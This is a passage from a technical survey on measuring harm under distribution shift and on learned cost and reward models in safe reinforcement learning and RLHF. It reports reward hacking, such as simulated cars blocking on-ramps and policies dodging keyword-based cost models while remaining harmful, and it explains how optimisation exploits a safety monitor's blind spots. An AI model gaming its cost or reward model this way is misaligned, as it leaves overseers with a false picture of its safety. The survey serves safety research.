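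This correction keeps the trade-off between the two errors constant, but it doesn't guarantee that missed harm stays under a limit. If the limit is 1% of traffic, the service still meets it at 5% harm without moving the threshold, and under pure label shift it would meet it until harm reached 10%. If the limit is 0.2%, the catch rate at 5% harm has to rise to 96%.

### Why rare harm is hard to measure

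With n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target examples and k classes, Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here ŵ is the list of estimated weights, w is the list of true weights and C is a constant. σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix and measures how well the model's outputs separate the classes. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class, so σ is small when harm is rare, however good the model is.

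The bound applies only when n exceeds 80 log n / σ². In the example, σ is 0.018, so the bound requires about 3.8 million labelled source messages. If half of the labelled messages were harmful, σ would be 0.42 and about 3,700 would be enough. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend a balanced training set when developers can choose which classes to collect. The requirement is a worst case, and fewer messages can be enough in practice. By an ordinary error calculation, the estimate of 5% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points with 100,000 source messages and 100,000 target messages.

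That calculation assumes the false-alarm rate has stayed the same. When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, so a small change in the false-alarm rate looks like a large change in harm. Suppose harm stays at 2% but the model starts flagging 6% of benign messages instead of 5%. BBSE then estimates harm at 3.2%. If the false-alarm rate instead falls to 3%, the estimate is negative, and rounding it up to zero would suggest harm had disappeared. The catch rate matters much less here. A fall from 90% to 80% would only lower the estimate from 2% to 1.8%.

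Small labelled sets leave the false-alarm rate very uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so if it flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the corrected estimate is zero. But with only 3 errors in 94, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. If the classifier flags 5% of pairs, the share that are similar could be anything from zero to 5%.

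A low catch rate also makes the estimate less precise, because, as Fiedler notes, its variance grows as 1 / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)². *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checks the work of transaction agents and catches about a fifth of their defects. If the model flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate is roughly 29% to 56%. In one set of cases it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true rate from that result.

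### Regularised and maximum-likelihood variants

One way to handle a noisy weight estimate is to shrink it towards 1, the value that means no shift. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) estimates how far each weight is from 1, with a penalty on large departures, and then multiplies the result by a factor λ between 0 and 1. The paper's error bound requires no minimum sample size. But when harm is rising, the shrinkage is dangerous because it makes the increase look smaller. With λ = ½, a weight of 2.5 becomes 1.75, and the operator would plan for 3.5% harm when the true rate is 5%.

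Another option is to use more of the model's output. A flag rate treats a message that barely passes the threshold like one the model is certain about. The maximum-likelihood method, which dates from 2002, uses the predicted probabilities in a loop:

1. Start with the source's harm rate.
2. Correct each target message's probability for the current estimate, with the formula above.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat until it settles.

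The loop works even if the flags are the only source of probabilities, which are 27% for a flagged message and 0.2% for an unflagged one. The estimate in the example then rises from 2% to 2.7%, 3.3% and 3.9%, and eventually reaches 5%, the same answer as BBSE. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood is concave, so the loop can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

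Finer probabilities help only if they are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the messages given a 30% probability of harm are harmful. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) splits the error of maximum likelihood into two parts. Sampling error shrinks as the target sample grows. The rest is proportional to the model's miscalibration, and more target data doesn't remove it. The paper also shows that BBSE is roughly the same method with a very coarse form of calibration, which explains why it is less precise. In the paper's experiments, maximum likelihood with good calibration had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE.

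Alexandari and colleagues compared ways of calibrating a network. Temperature scaling divides all of the network's raw scores by one constant. Bias-corrected scaling also adds a constant for each class. For a two-class harm model, this amounts to fitting a logistic curve. The table gives the median squared error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000, for photographs in ten classes under large shifts, with 8,000 examples from each side of the shift. All three methods in the table use predicted probabilities.

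| Calibration | Maximum likelihood | BBSE | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Bias-corrected | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

Maximum likelihood went from worst to best once the calibration removed systematic bias, but the regularised method did better with 100 classes, mild shifts and the largest sample.

These experiments created the shift by resampling images by label, so the label-shift assumption held by construction. They show which method uses the data best when the assumption is true, but not what happens when it is false.

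### Following a rate that keeps moving

Harm rates can drift from day to day, so an operator who applies BBSE to a window of recent traffic has to choose its length. As Lipton and colleagues describe, a longer window reduces sampling error but makes the estimate more out of date. Suppose harm climbs steadily from 2% to 5% over 30 days, with 10,000 messages a day. On the last day, a one-day window gives an estimate of 5%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. A 30-day window has a margin of only 0.1 points, but its estimate is centred on the 30-day average of 3.5%. A seven-day window is a reasonable compromise, with an estimate of 4.7% and a margin of about 0.25 points.

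*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) instead updates the evidence for a shift with every prediction. It takes the ratio of each output's probability after the shift to its probability before, and adds up the logarithms of these ratios. In the example, a flag is 1.38 times as likely at 5% harm as at 2%, and a message without a flag is 0.97 times as likely. The sum becomes strong evidence within a few thousand messages.

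When labels arrive gradually, for example as users' complaints are resolved, the operator can use them to test a correction it has already chosen. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) develops a test that checks whether the correction is consistent with the incoming labels but doesn't measure the size of the shift.

### Two harm rates behind one flag rate

Now suppose that harm rises to 10% of traffic while the catch rate falls to 47.5%. The flag rate is 9.25% again.

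| Share of traffic | Harm 5%, catch rate 90% | Harm 10%, catch rate 47.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 4.50% | 4.75% |
| Benign and flagged | 4.75% | 4.50% |
| All flagged | 9.25% | 9.25% |
| BBSE estimate of harm | 5% | 5% |
| BBSE estimate of missed harm | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| True missed harm | 0.5% | 5.25% |

The flag rate alone cannot separate these cases because it is a single number that depends on both the harm rate and the catch rate. BBSE estimates the harm rate by assuming that the catch rate is still 90%. If the service's limit on missed harm is 1%, the operator would conclude in both cases that the service meets it, but in the right-hand case missed harm is more than five times the limit.

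As in the earlier example, a catch rate of 47.5% could mean that half of the harmful messages use new wording and the model flags them no more often than benign messages. BBSE then correctly measures harmful messages with the old wording at 5% of traffic, but counts those with the new wording as benign.

Maximum likelihood has the same problem if the new harmful messages' scores are distributed like those of benign messages. More traffic would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. Lowering the threshold would not help much either, because the model would flag the new harmful messages only as often as benign ones.

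### Checks that can refute the assumption

A flag rate contradicts label shift only if it is below 5% or above 90%, because any value in between fits some harm rate. Scores allow a stricter check. Suppose that at the source 70% of harmful messages score high and 20% score medium, compared with 1% and 4% of benign messages. At the target, 2.65% of all messages score high and 6.6% score medium, so the flag rate is again 9.25%. The high scores imply a harm rate of 2.4%, while the medium scores imply 16%. No single harm rate fits both, so something other than the harm rate has changed.

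Lipton and colleagues propose a more general version of this check. The operator reweights the labelled source examples by the estimated weights and compares them with the target data on any chosen features. Under label shift, the reweighted source and the target should match to within sampling error. Comparing wording could reveal the new kind of harm even if the harm model's scores do not, but a harmless new topic would also make the check fail. Passing the check proves little, because new harm can resemble benign messages on the chosen features too.

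Wu and Resnick suggest running two independent classifiers. If their estimates are similar under one assumption but different under another, the first assumption is more credible. Similar estimates are weaker evidence when the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, as two harm models trained on similar data might.

Wu and Resnick also consider the alternative of a stable calibration curve, where the harmful share of messages with a given score is the same at the source and the target. Covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee this, because different texts can get the same score and their mix can change. Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier.

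| What stayed fixed in the simulation | Classifier | True rate | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming stable calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Appearance of each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Both classifiers were accurate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one the strong classifier was off by a few points and the weak one was useless.

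Wu and Resnick then used Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, to estimate the share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for each week of 2022. The choice of assumption changed the estimates far more than sampling error did, and late in the year it determined whether Twitter or Reddit came out as more toxic. In May 2022 the API began giving many comments much lower scores. The estimates that assumed label shift immediately dropped sharply, while those that assumed stable calibration barely moved. Toxicity itself is unlikely to have fallen so sharply that week, so they take this as a reason to prefer stable calibration for toxic comments.

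### Relaxing the assumption

If the error comes from a changing mix of known harms, the operator can treat each kind as its own class. In the example of scams and veiled threats, the flag rate is 8.65% after threats become more common, and two-class BBSE then estimates missed harm at 0.4% when the true figure is 1.1%. If the model also predicts the kind of harm, BBSE can solve for separate weights for scams, threats and benign messages, and the changed mix no longer causes an error.

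Unknown kinds of harm are harder to handle. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) allows a small part of the target data to come from none of the known classes. It proves that maximum likelihood is robust to this contamination, with an error that depends on how much there is, not what it looks like. This is reassuring when the contamination is small compared with the harm rate. In the case with 10% harm, however, the new kind makes up 5% of traffic, as much as all the harm the method can recognise, and the estimate is off by 5 points.

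A few labels from the target remove the need to assume fixed error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of automated ones to estimate the failure rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate together. To limit noise, it keeps the last two within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that use one pair of error rates for all cases. Fitting separate rates for different levels of the automated judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

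It takes few labels to tell a 5% rate of harm from a 10% rate. If the true rate were 10%, labeling about 150 randomly chosen messages would on average give 20-to-1 evidence for 10% over 5%. The sample has to come from all traffic, not just from the flagged messages.

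## When the policy itself causes the shift

Training an agent or a chatbot against a cost model causes distribution shift, even when outside conditions such as users' wording stay the same. Developers label the behaviour of one policy, fit the cost model to those labels, and then use the model to search for a policy that earns more reward. The new policy behaves differently, so the cost model has to score behaviour that was rare in its training data. This is covariate shift, but the search also steers the policy towards behaviour whose cost the model underestimates.

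### Selection favours the model's mistakes

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 candidate behaviours, of which 100 are unsafe. Its cost model has the same error rates as the harm model in the recurring example, so it flags 90% of unsafe behaviours and 5% of safe ones. It passes 10 unsafe behaviours and 855 safe ones. Only 1.2% of what passes is unsafe, so a developer who checked a random sample would find few unsafe behaviours.

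The agent, however, picks the behaviour with the highest reward. If reward were unrelated to safety, its choice would be unsafe 1.2% of the time. But unsafe behaviour often earns more reward, as when a delivery robot saves time by cutting across traffic. If the unsafe behaviours earn the most reward, the agent is certain to choose one of the 10 unsafe behaviours that passed, which has a predicted cost of zero.

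The risk grows with how hard the agent searches. An agent that compares 10 randomly chosen behaviours that passed has an 11% chance of ending up with an unsafe one. The chance is about half with 60 behaviours and 93% with 200. A cost model that is adequate for a weak optimiser can therefore be useless for a strong one.

### A bound on the error under a new policy

How much worse the error can get depends on how far the new policy moves from the old one. Let ρ_old and ρ_new be the occupancy measures of the two policies, multiplied by 1 − γ so that each sums to 1. Costs are then averages per step. Let e = c* − ĉ be the cost model's error, which is positive where the model underestimates. The average error under the new policy is

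E_new[e] = Σ ρ_new e = Σ (√ρ_old × e) × (ρ_new / √ρ_old).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Hence

E_new[e] ≤ √(Σ ρ_old e²) × √(Σ ρ_new² / ρ_old) = RMSE_old × √(1 + χ²).

RMSE_old is the root-mean-square error under the old policy, and χ² = Σ ρ_new² / ρ_old − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. If RMSE_old is 0.05, the bound on the average error is 0.05 when the policy has not changed (χ² = 0) and 0.25 when χ² = 24. A policy reaches χ² = 24 if it restricts itself to the highest-reward 4% of the old policy's behaviour. A chatbot that writes 50 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward reaches about the same value.

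The bound is exact in the selection example if the old policy picks at random from the 865 behaviours that passed and the new one picks at random from the 10 unsafe ones among them. The root-mean-square error is √(10/865), or 0.11, and √(1 + χ²) is 9.3, so the bound is their product, 1. The new policy's average error is also 1, because everything it does is unsafe and has a predicted cost of zero.

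Developers can estimate both factors. They can estimate the error using labels from the old policy alone, and the divergence using unlabelled behaviour from both policies, with a separator estimating the density ratio as in importance weighting. This bound has no counterpart to the unmeasurable λ in the HΔH bound, because the same true cost applies to both policies. Developers also choose the new policy, so they can keep χ² small, which an operator facing new user messages cannot do. But if the new policy does anything the old one never did, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

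For rare harm, even a small χ² is too much. Suppose the harm model screens a chatbot's responses and misses harm in 0.2% of them. Applying the same argument to missed harm, after subtracting its average, gives

missed harm (new) ≤ missed harm (old) + standard deviation (old) × √χ².

The standard deviation is 4.5 percentage points, so at χ² = 1 missed harm could be as high as 4.7%. To guarantee that it stays under 1%, the developers would need to keep χ² below 0.032. Even keeping the better of two responses gives a χ² of 0.33, though a simpler argument gives a tighter bound in that case. Choosing between two responses can at most double how often any outcome occurs, so missed harm is at most 0.4%.

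### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same inequality to study reward hacking, in which a policy optimised for a proxy of the true reward earns less true reward than a base policy. The paper calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount.

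Let G be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Their theorem is

G ≥ (1/r) × [G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The proof scales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By Cauchy-Schwarz, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

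A cost is a negative reward, so the signs flip. If A is the rise in true cost and Â the rise in predicted cost, in the same units,

A ≤ (1/r) × [Â + √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.9, the bound is A ≤ 1.11 Â + 0.48 √χ². The theorem guarantees that the true cost has not risen only if the predicted cost falls by at least 0.44 standard deviations at χ² = 1, or 2.1 at χ² = 24. Training under a constraint does little to push the predicted cost down that far, since a policy earns more reward by staying close to the limit. If the predicted cost does not change, the true cost may rise by up to 0.48 standard deviations at χ² = 1 and 2.4 at χ² = 24.

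A better proxy permits a larger guaranteed improvement. At a given χ², the most that the theorem can guarantee is 0.27 √χ² for r = 0.5 and 0.63 √χ² for r = 0.9. (Laidlaw and colleagues write that the bound decreases with r, but their formula for this maximum increases.)

They tested the idea in five environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely.
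- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In a diabetes simulator, the proxy favours spending less on insulin, while the true reward reflects the patient's health.
- For a chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one serves as the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered.

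In each environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on occupancy (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
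| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on actions, which is the usual one for language models, uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to compare what the two policies do in the same state. In the diabetes simulator this was not enough, because giving slightly less insulin at every step is a small change in action that eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy counts the unusual glucose levels themselves. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the only choice is between KL and χ². A response that becomes 1,000 times more likely counts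 as about 7 in the average that defines the KL divergence and about 1,000 in the one that defines χ², so χ² deters rare responses more strongly. One cell is empty because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the larger reward model, having found that enough optimisation could exploit that model as well.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that these penalty strengths are the ones that gave the best true reward, which a developer would not know. Instead of penalising distance, they train the policy against the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. They found this worst case exactly, and in terms of cost it gives

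A ≤ r Â + √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − Â²).

When the predicted cost has not changed, this is r times the earlier bound, a large improvement for a weak proxy. The harm model in the recurring example is a weak proxy. It catches 90% of harmful messages, but most of its flags are false alarms, so their correlation with true harm is only 0.48. If the flag rate stays the same and χ² is 1, harm could rise from 2% to 28% under the earlier bound, but only to 14% under the worst-case bound.

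In the experiments, worst-case training gave better worst-case rewards than the occupancy penalty and competitive true rewards. Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the original penalty had reached states that the base policy never visited. The network that estimated the density ratio had been trained too little to detect these states, and longer training reduced the visits. The worst possible reward in those states has no lower limit, so they excluded the affected runs from the worst-case scores and reported the share of such visits separately. The scores therefore omit behaviour for which the theory gives no guarantee. The method also needs a value for r, and they know of no principled way to choose one. They searched over several values and settled on ones from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes.

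### Frozen rewards and new agents

Researchers encountered this problem in learned rewards before they studied it in learned costs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback while an agent learns from the model. One advantage it listed is that developers can later substitute a more capable agent. The user keeps giving feedback, so the reward model can adapt to what the new agent does.

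A new agent trained on a frozen learned reward, without further feedback, may fail even if the original agent behaved well. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) tested this on Atari games. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites their test as evidence of such failures but, because it took up only half a page, studies the question at greater length. The paper calls the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and a new agent trained from scratch on the frozen reward the relearner.

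In the HalfCheetah environment, which simulates a running robot, they generated preferences from the true reward and varied the sampler's training from 1 million to 8 million steps, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten reward functions and trained five relearners on each. Samplers that trained longer earned more true reward, but relearners trained on the resulting reward functions earned less.

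The likely reason is that a well-trained sampler rarely runs badly, so nearly all the comparisons are between good runs. A relearner starts with random movements, which few of the comparisons cover, so the reward model gives it poor guidance. In terms of the χ² bound, the relearner's early behaviour is far from the behaviour that produced the labels. An agent's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its reward or cost model will work for another agent, especially one with a different robot body.

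McKinney and colleagues found a partial remedy in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The sampler seldom went outside, and a single reward network overestimated the reward for some outside squares. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because the networks' errors tended to cancel out. However, the environments were simple, and an ensemble of reward models gave only a limited improvement in Liu and colleagues' chatbot experiments.

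### New labels in each round: Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF applies a learned cost to a language model and renews the labels as the model changes. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score its cost. The cost model learns from both safety labels and comparisons. For two responses to the same prompt, of which y₁ is the more harmful, it minimises

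−log σ(ĉ(y₁) − ĉ(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ ĉ(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ ĉ(y₂)),

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability. The first term uses the comparison and the others use the labels, so that harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below.

Suppose a harmful response scores 2 and a harmless one −1, which gives a loss of 0.49. Adding 10 to both scores raises the loss to about 9, because the harmless response now scores 9 and the label terms penalize its positive score. When Dai and colleagues trained on comparisons alone, the sign of the score matched the safety label only 55.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% when they also used the labels.

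The language model then learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost. After each step the multiplier λ changes according to

log λ_new = log λ + α λ × (average predicted cost − limit),

where α sets the speed. With α = 0.04 and λ = 0.5, an average predicted cost 2 points over the limit raises λ to 0.52. Once the average falls below the limit, λ shrinks and training puts more weight on helpfulness. This update responds only to the predicted cost. If the language model finds harmful responses that score low, λ falls while the true cost rises.

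Dai and colleagues trained their language model in three rounds. In each round, they generated responses with the latest model, had people label them, and trained new reward and cost models before training the language model further. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model to find weaknesses that the existing prompts had not exposed. Dai and colleagues warn that the reward and cost models predict correctly only within a range, and that continuing to train the language model against the same ones easily leads to reward hacking. They compare checkpoints and stop before over-optimisation for this reason, but it is an equally good reason to collect new labels.

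The labelled data show how far the policy moved:

| Round | Pairs with two harmful responses | New cost model ranks a pair correctly | New cost model labels a response correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 21% | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 74.2% | 85.9% |

The last two columns do not measure decoupling, because each round has its own cost model. Measuring it would require testing the first round's model on responses from later rounds. Labelling accuracy probably fell after the first round because the cases were harder, with prompts designed to defeat the model and fewer blatantly harmful responses. Accuracy also does not show the share of harmful responses that a cost model catches. Only about 11% of responses in the third round's pairs were harmful, so on data with that mix, a model that labelled every response harmless would be right about 89% of the time.

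Human judgement gives better evidence that the procedure worked. On a separate set of prompts, annotators judged 53% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Each round of labelling took about three weeks, including quality control, and the labels cost around $70,000 in total.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that Safe RLHF's cost model relies more on keywords than on meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model scores the response as unsafe even though it only suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. A policy trained against such a model could lower its predicted cost by avoiding certain words while remaining just as harmful. Pandit and colleagues also argue that comparisons outnumber labels and can push the predicted cost of harmless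 responses above zero, since six responses to a prompt give 15 comparisons but only six labels. In the loss that Dai and colleagues print, however, every comparison includes the labels for both responses, so the label terms grow just as fast. Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model on labels alone and prove a limit on how far the policy can exceed the constraint, but that constraint is also on a learned cost.

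### What a high-confidence certificate covers

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets even the constraint on predicted cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test for this. High-Confidence RLHF sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate model on the rest under a deliberately strict cost constraint. It then generates responses to the held-out prompts, scores them with the cost model and computes an upper confidence bound on the average predicted cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability that it returns a model whose average predicted cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

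Suppose the limit is 0 and the responses to 1,000 held-out prompts have an average predicted cost of −0.5, with a standard deviation of 5. For δ = 0.1, the margin of error is 1.28 × 5/√1000 ≈ 0.2. The upper bound is −0.3, so the model passes. The test uses the new policy's own responses, so it accounts for how the policy change affects the predicted cost.

Chittepu and colleagues define safety as an average learned cost below the limit, so the certificate covers the predicted cost in the error identity but not the cost model's error on the held-out responses. If the cost model underestimates by 1 on average, the true cost in the example is 0.5 and the certified model is over the limit. With 100,000 prompts, the margin would shrink to 0.02, but the error would still be 1. The same test would certify the true cost if people, not the cost model, scored the held-out responses.

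The limit of 0 also may not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful. Unlike Dai and colleagues, Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone, so nothing in the loss places zero at that boundary. Adding 3 to every score would make the example fail the test, and subtracting 3 would let much more harmful models pass.

In 30 trials with a small language model and δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. That is about the minimum number of trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. But the trials measured safety with the method's own learned cost function, so they check the statistical test rather than whether the responses are safe. A comparison by GPT-4 on 100 new prompts is more informative. It rated the high-confidence model's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. The guarantee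 also assumes that the distribution of prompts stays the same after release. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

### Constraining the whole cost distribution

A limit on average cost can allow rare disasters, so *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of learned costs. The method sorts the costs of the new policy and of a reference policy, then compares them quantile by quantile, for example median with median and worst 1% with worst 1%. The goal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference's at any quantile.

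Chittepu and colleagues train with a weaker constraint. It adds up the quantile gaps where the new policy has a lower cost and requires the total to be at least 10, without subtracting the gaps where it has a higher cost. A policy whose cost is 10.2 lower over 99% of the distribution and 50 higher in the worst 1% would satisfy it. They report that the gaps where the new policy has a higher cost typically approach zero during training. They also offer versions that give more weight to the high-cost quantiles.

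They tested seven weightings, with three training runs each. The learned cost model from training scored responses to ordinary test prompts and classified 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe. As an independent check, GPT-4o-mini compared responses on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Weighting of quantiles | Safe according to the cost model | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: less harmful / tie / more harmful |
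|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| One high quantile | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| Upper tail only | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Linear | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% | 25% / 50% / 26% |
| Power | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

All seven clearly beat the model that had no safety training, winning 67% to 77% of comparisons, but Safe RLHF also won 68% of its comparisons with that model. Their results against Safe RLHF were mixed. The power weighting had the clearest advantage, winning 30% of comparisons and losing 21%, with a spread of under 3 points between runs. For several others, the spread was larger than the difference between wins and losses. The cost model's ratings also predicted the HarmBench results poorly. It rated the version that weights one high quantile the least safe of the seven, yet that version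 won more of its HarmBench comparisons with Safe RLHF than it lost. The Wang version, which the cost model rated among the safest, won only as many as it lost.

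## Constraints inferred from demonstrations in new environments

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, also called inverse constraint learning, infers constraints from the rewarding behaviour that a safe expert avoids. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a drawing of two bridges. An agent earns reward for reaching its goal quickly, and the lower bridge is the shorter route, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The lion is missing from the simulator, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. The only sign of danger is that the expert takes the upper bridge.

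### The game between policy and constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn this kind of inference into a game with two levels. There are K tasks, each with a known reward r_k and recordings of an expert policy π_k^E, and all the tasks share one unknown constraint. J(π, f) is the average total of f over a run of policy π. Each round has two steps:

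1. Inner step: for each task, train a policy π_k that maximises J(π_k, r_k) subject to J(π_k, ĉ) ≤ δ, where ĉ is the current constraint and δ is a small tolerance.
2. Outer step: choose the new ĉ that maximises J(π_k, ĉ) − J(π_k^E, ĉ), averaged over the tasks and over all rounds so far.

The first round of the bridge example has no constraint, so the policy takes the lower bridge. The expert never takes it, so the outer step puts a cost on it. In the next round, the policy takes the upper bridge, as the expert does.

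Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the constraints produced this way yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and incurs almost no more true cost than the expert does. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, and it covers only the original task in the original environment.

Early tests in other environments were encouraging. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a simulated walking robot, the Ant, which had to stay on one side of a line. They then used the constraint to train an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple point-shaped robot that had to move in a circle. Both reached expert-level performance. Two simpler methods produced no violations on the new robots, which would be a perfect score if only violations were counted. But their agents earned less reward than one that ignored the constraint, probably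 because the learned constraints forbade far too much.

### What demonstrations leave undetermined

Two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits fit the demonstrations equally well. The usual training method makes this worse because it rewards the policy for some randomness, so the policy visits every reachable state with some probability. The outer step, which learns the constraint, can then improve its objective by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, including safe ones. Kim and colleagues note that such a constraint is likely to fail on a new task that requires visiting one of those states.

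They also give a condition for recovering the true constraint up to scale. The condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, each using its full cost allowance and none a mixture of the others. A grid of 49 squares with eight possible moves would need 392 experts. Kim and colleagues consider recovering the true constraint too strong a goal for realistic problems and settle for constraints that work well on average over new tasks of the same kind.

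Even demonstrations from 392 experts would leave one ambiguity, at least when costs are discounted and runs have no fixed end. Suppose γ = 0.7 and the learned cost includes an extra −7 for stepping into a certain room, 3 for each further step spent there and 10 for stepping out. After discounting, these terms sum to zero over any visit, so they don't change any policy's total cost and no demonstration can reveal them. But if the door jams half the time in a new environment, an agent that pushes at it collects −7 for each failed attempt, and nothing cancels it. The agent can lower its predicted cost this way and then exceed the true limit elsewhere.

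*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for all the costs that are consistent with an expert's behavior. The formula includes a potential shaping term that depends on the source environment's dynamics, meaning how actions lead from one state to the next. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, where the costs are known and the reward is learned. It proves that a learned reward is guaranteed to work under all nearby dynamics and all cost limits only if the demonstrations determine it up to a constant.

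### What exact inference recovers

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that when every step of the game is solved exactly, it recovers the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable. This set is larger than the failure set, which contains only states where the failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree.

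A car driving at 20 m/s towards a wall needs 40 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 m/s², so at that speed every position within 40 metres of the wall is in the tube. A car that brakes half as hard needs 80 metres, so its tube is larger even though the failure set is the same.

The proof first shows that avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube are the same task. A policy that never fails cannot enter a state from which failure is inevitable, and a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which is part of it. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish the two sets. The rest of the proof follows one round of the game:

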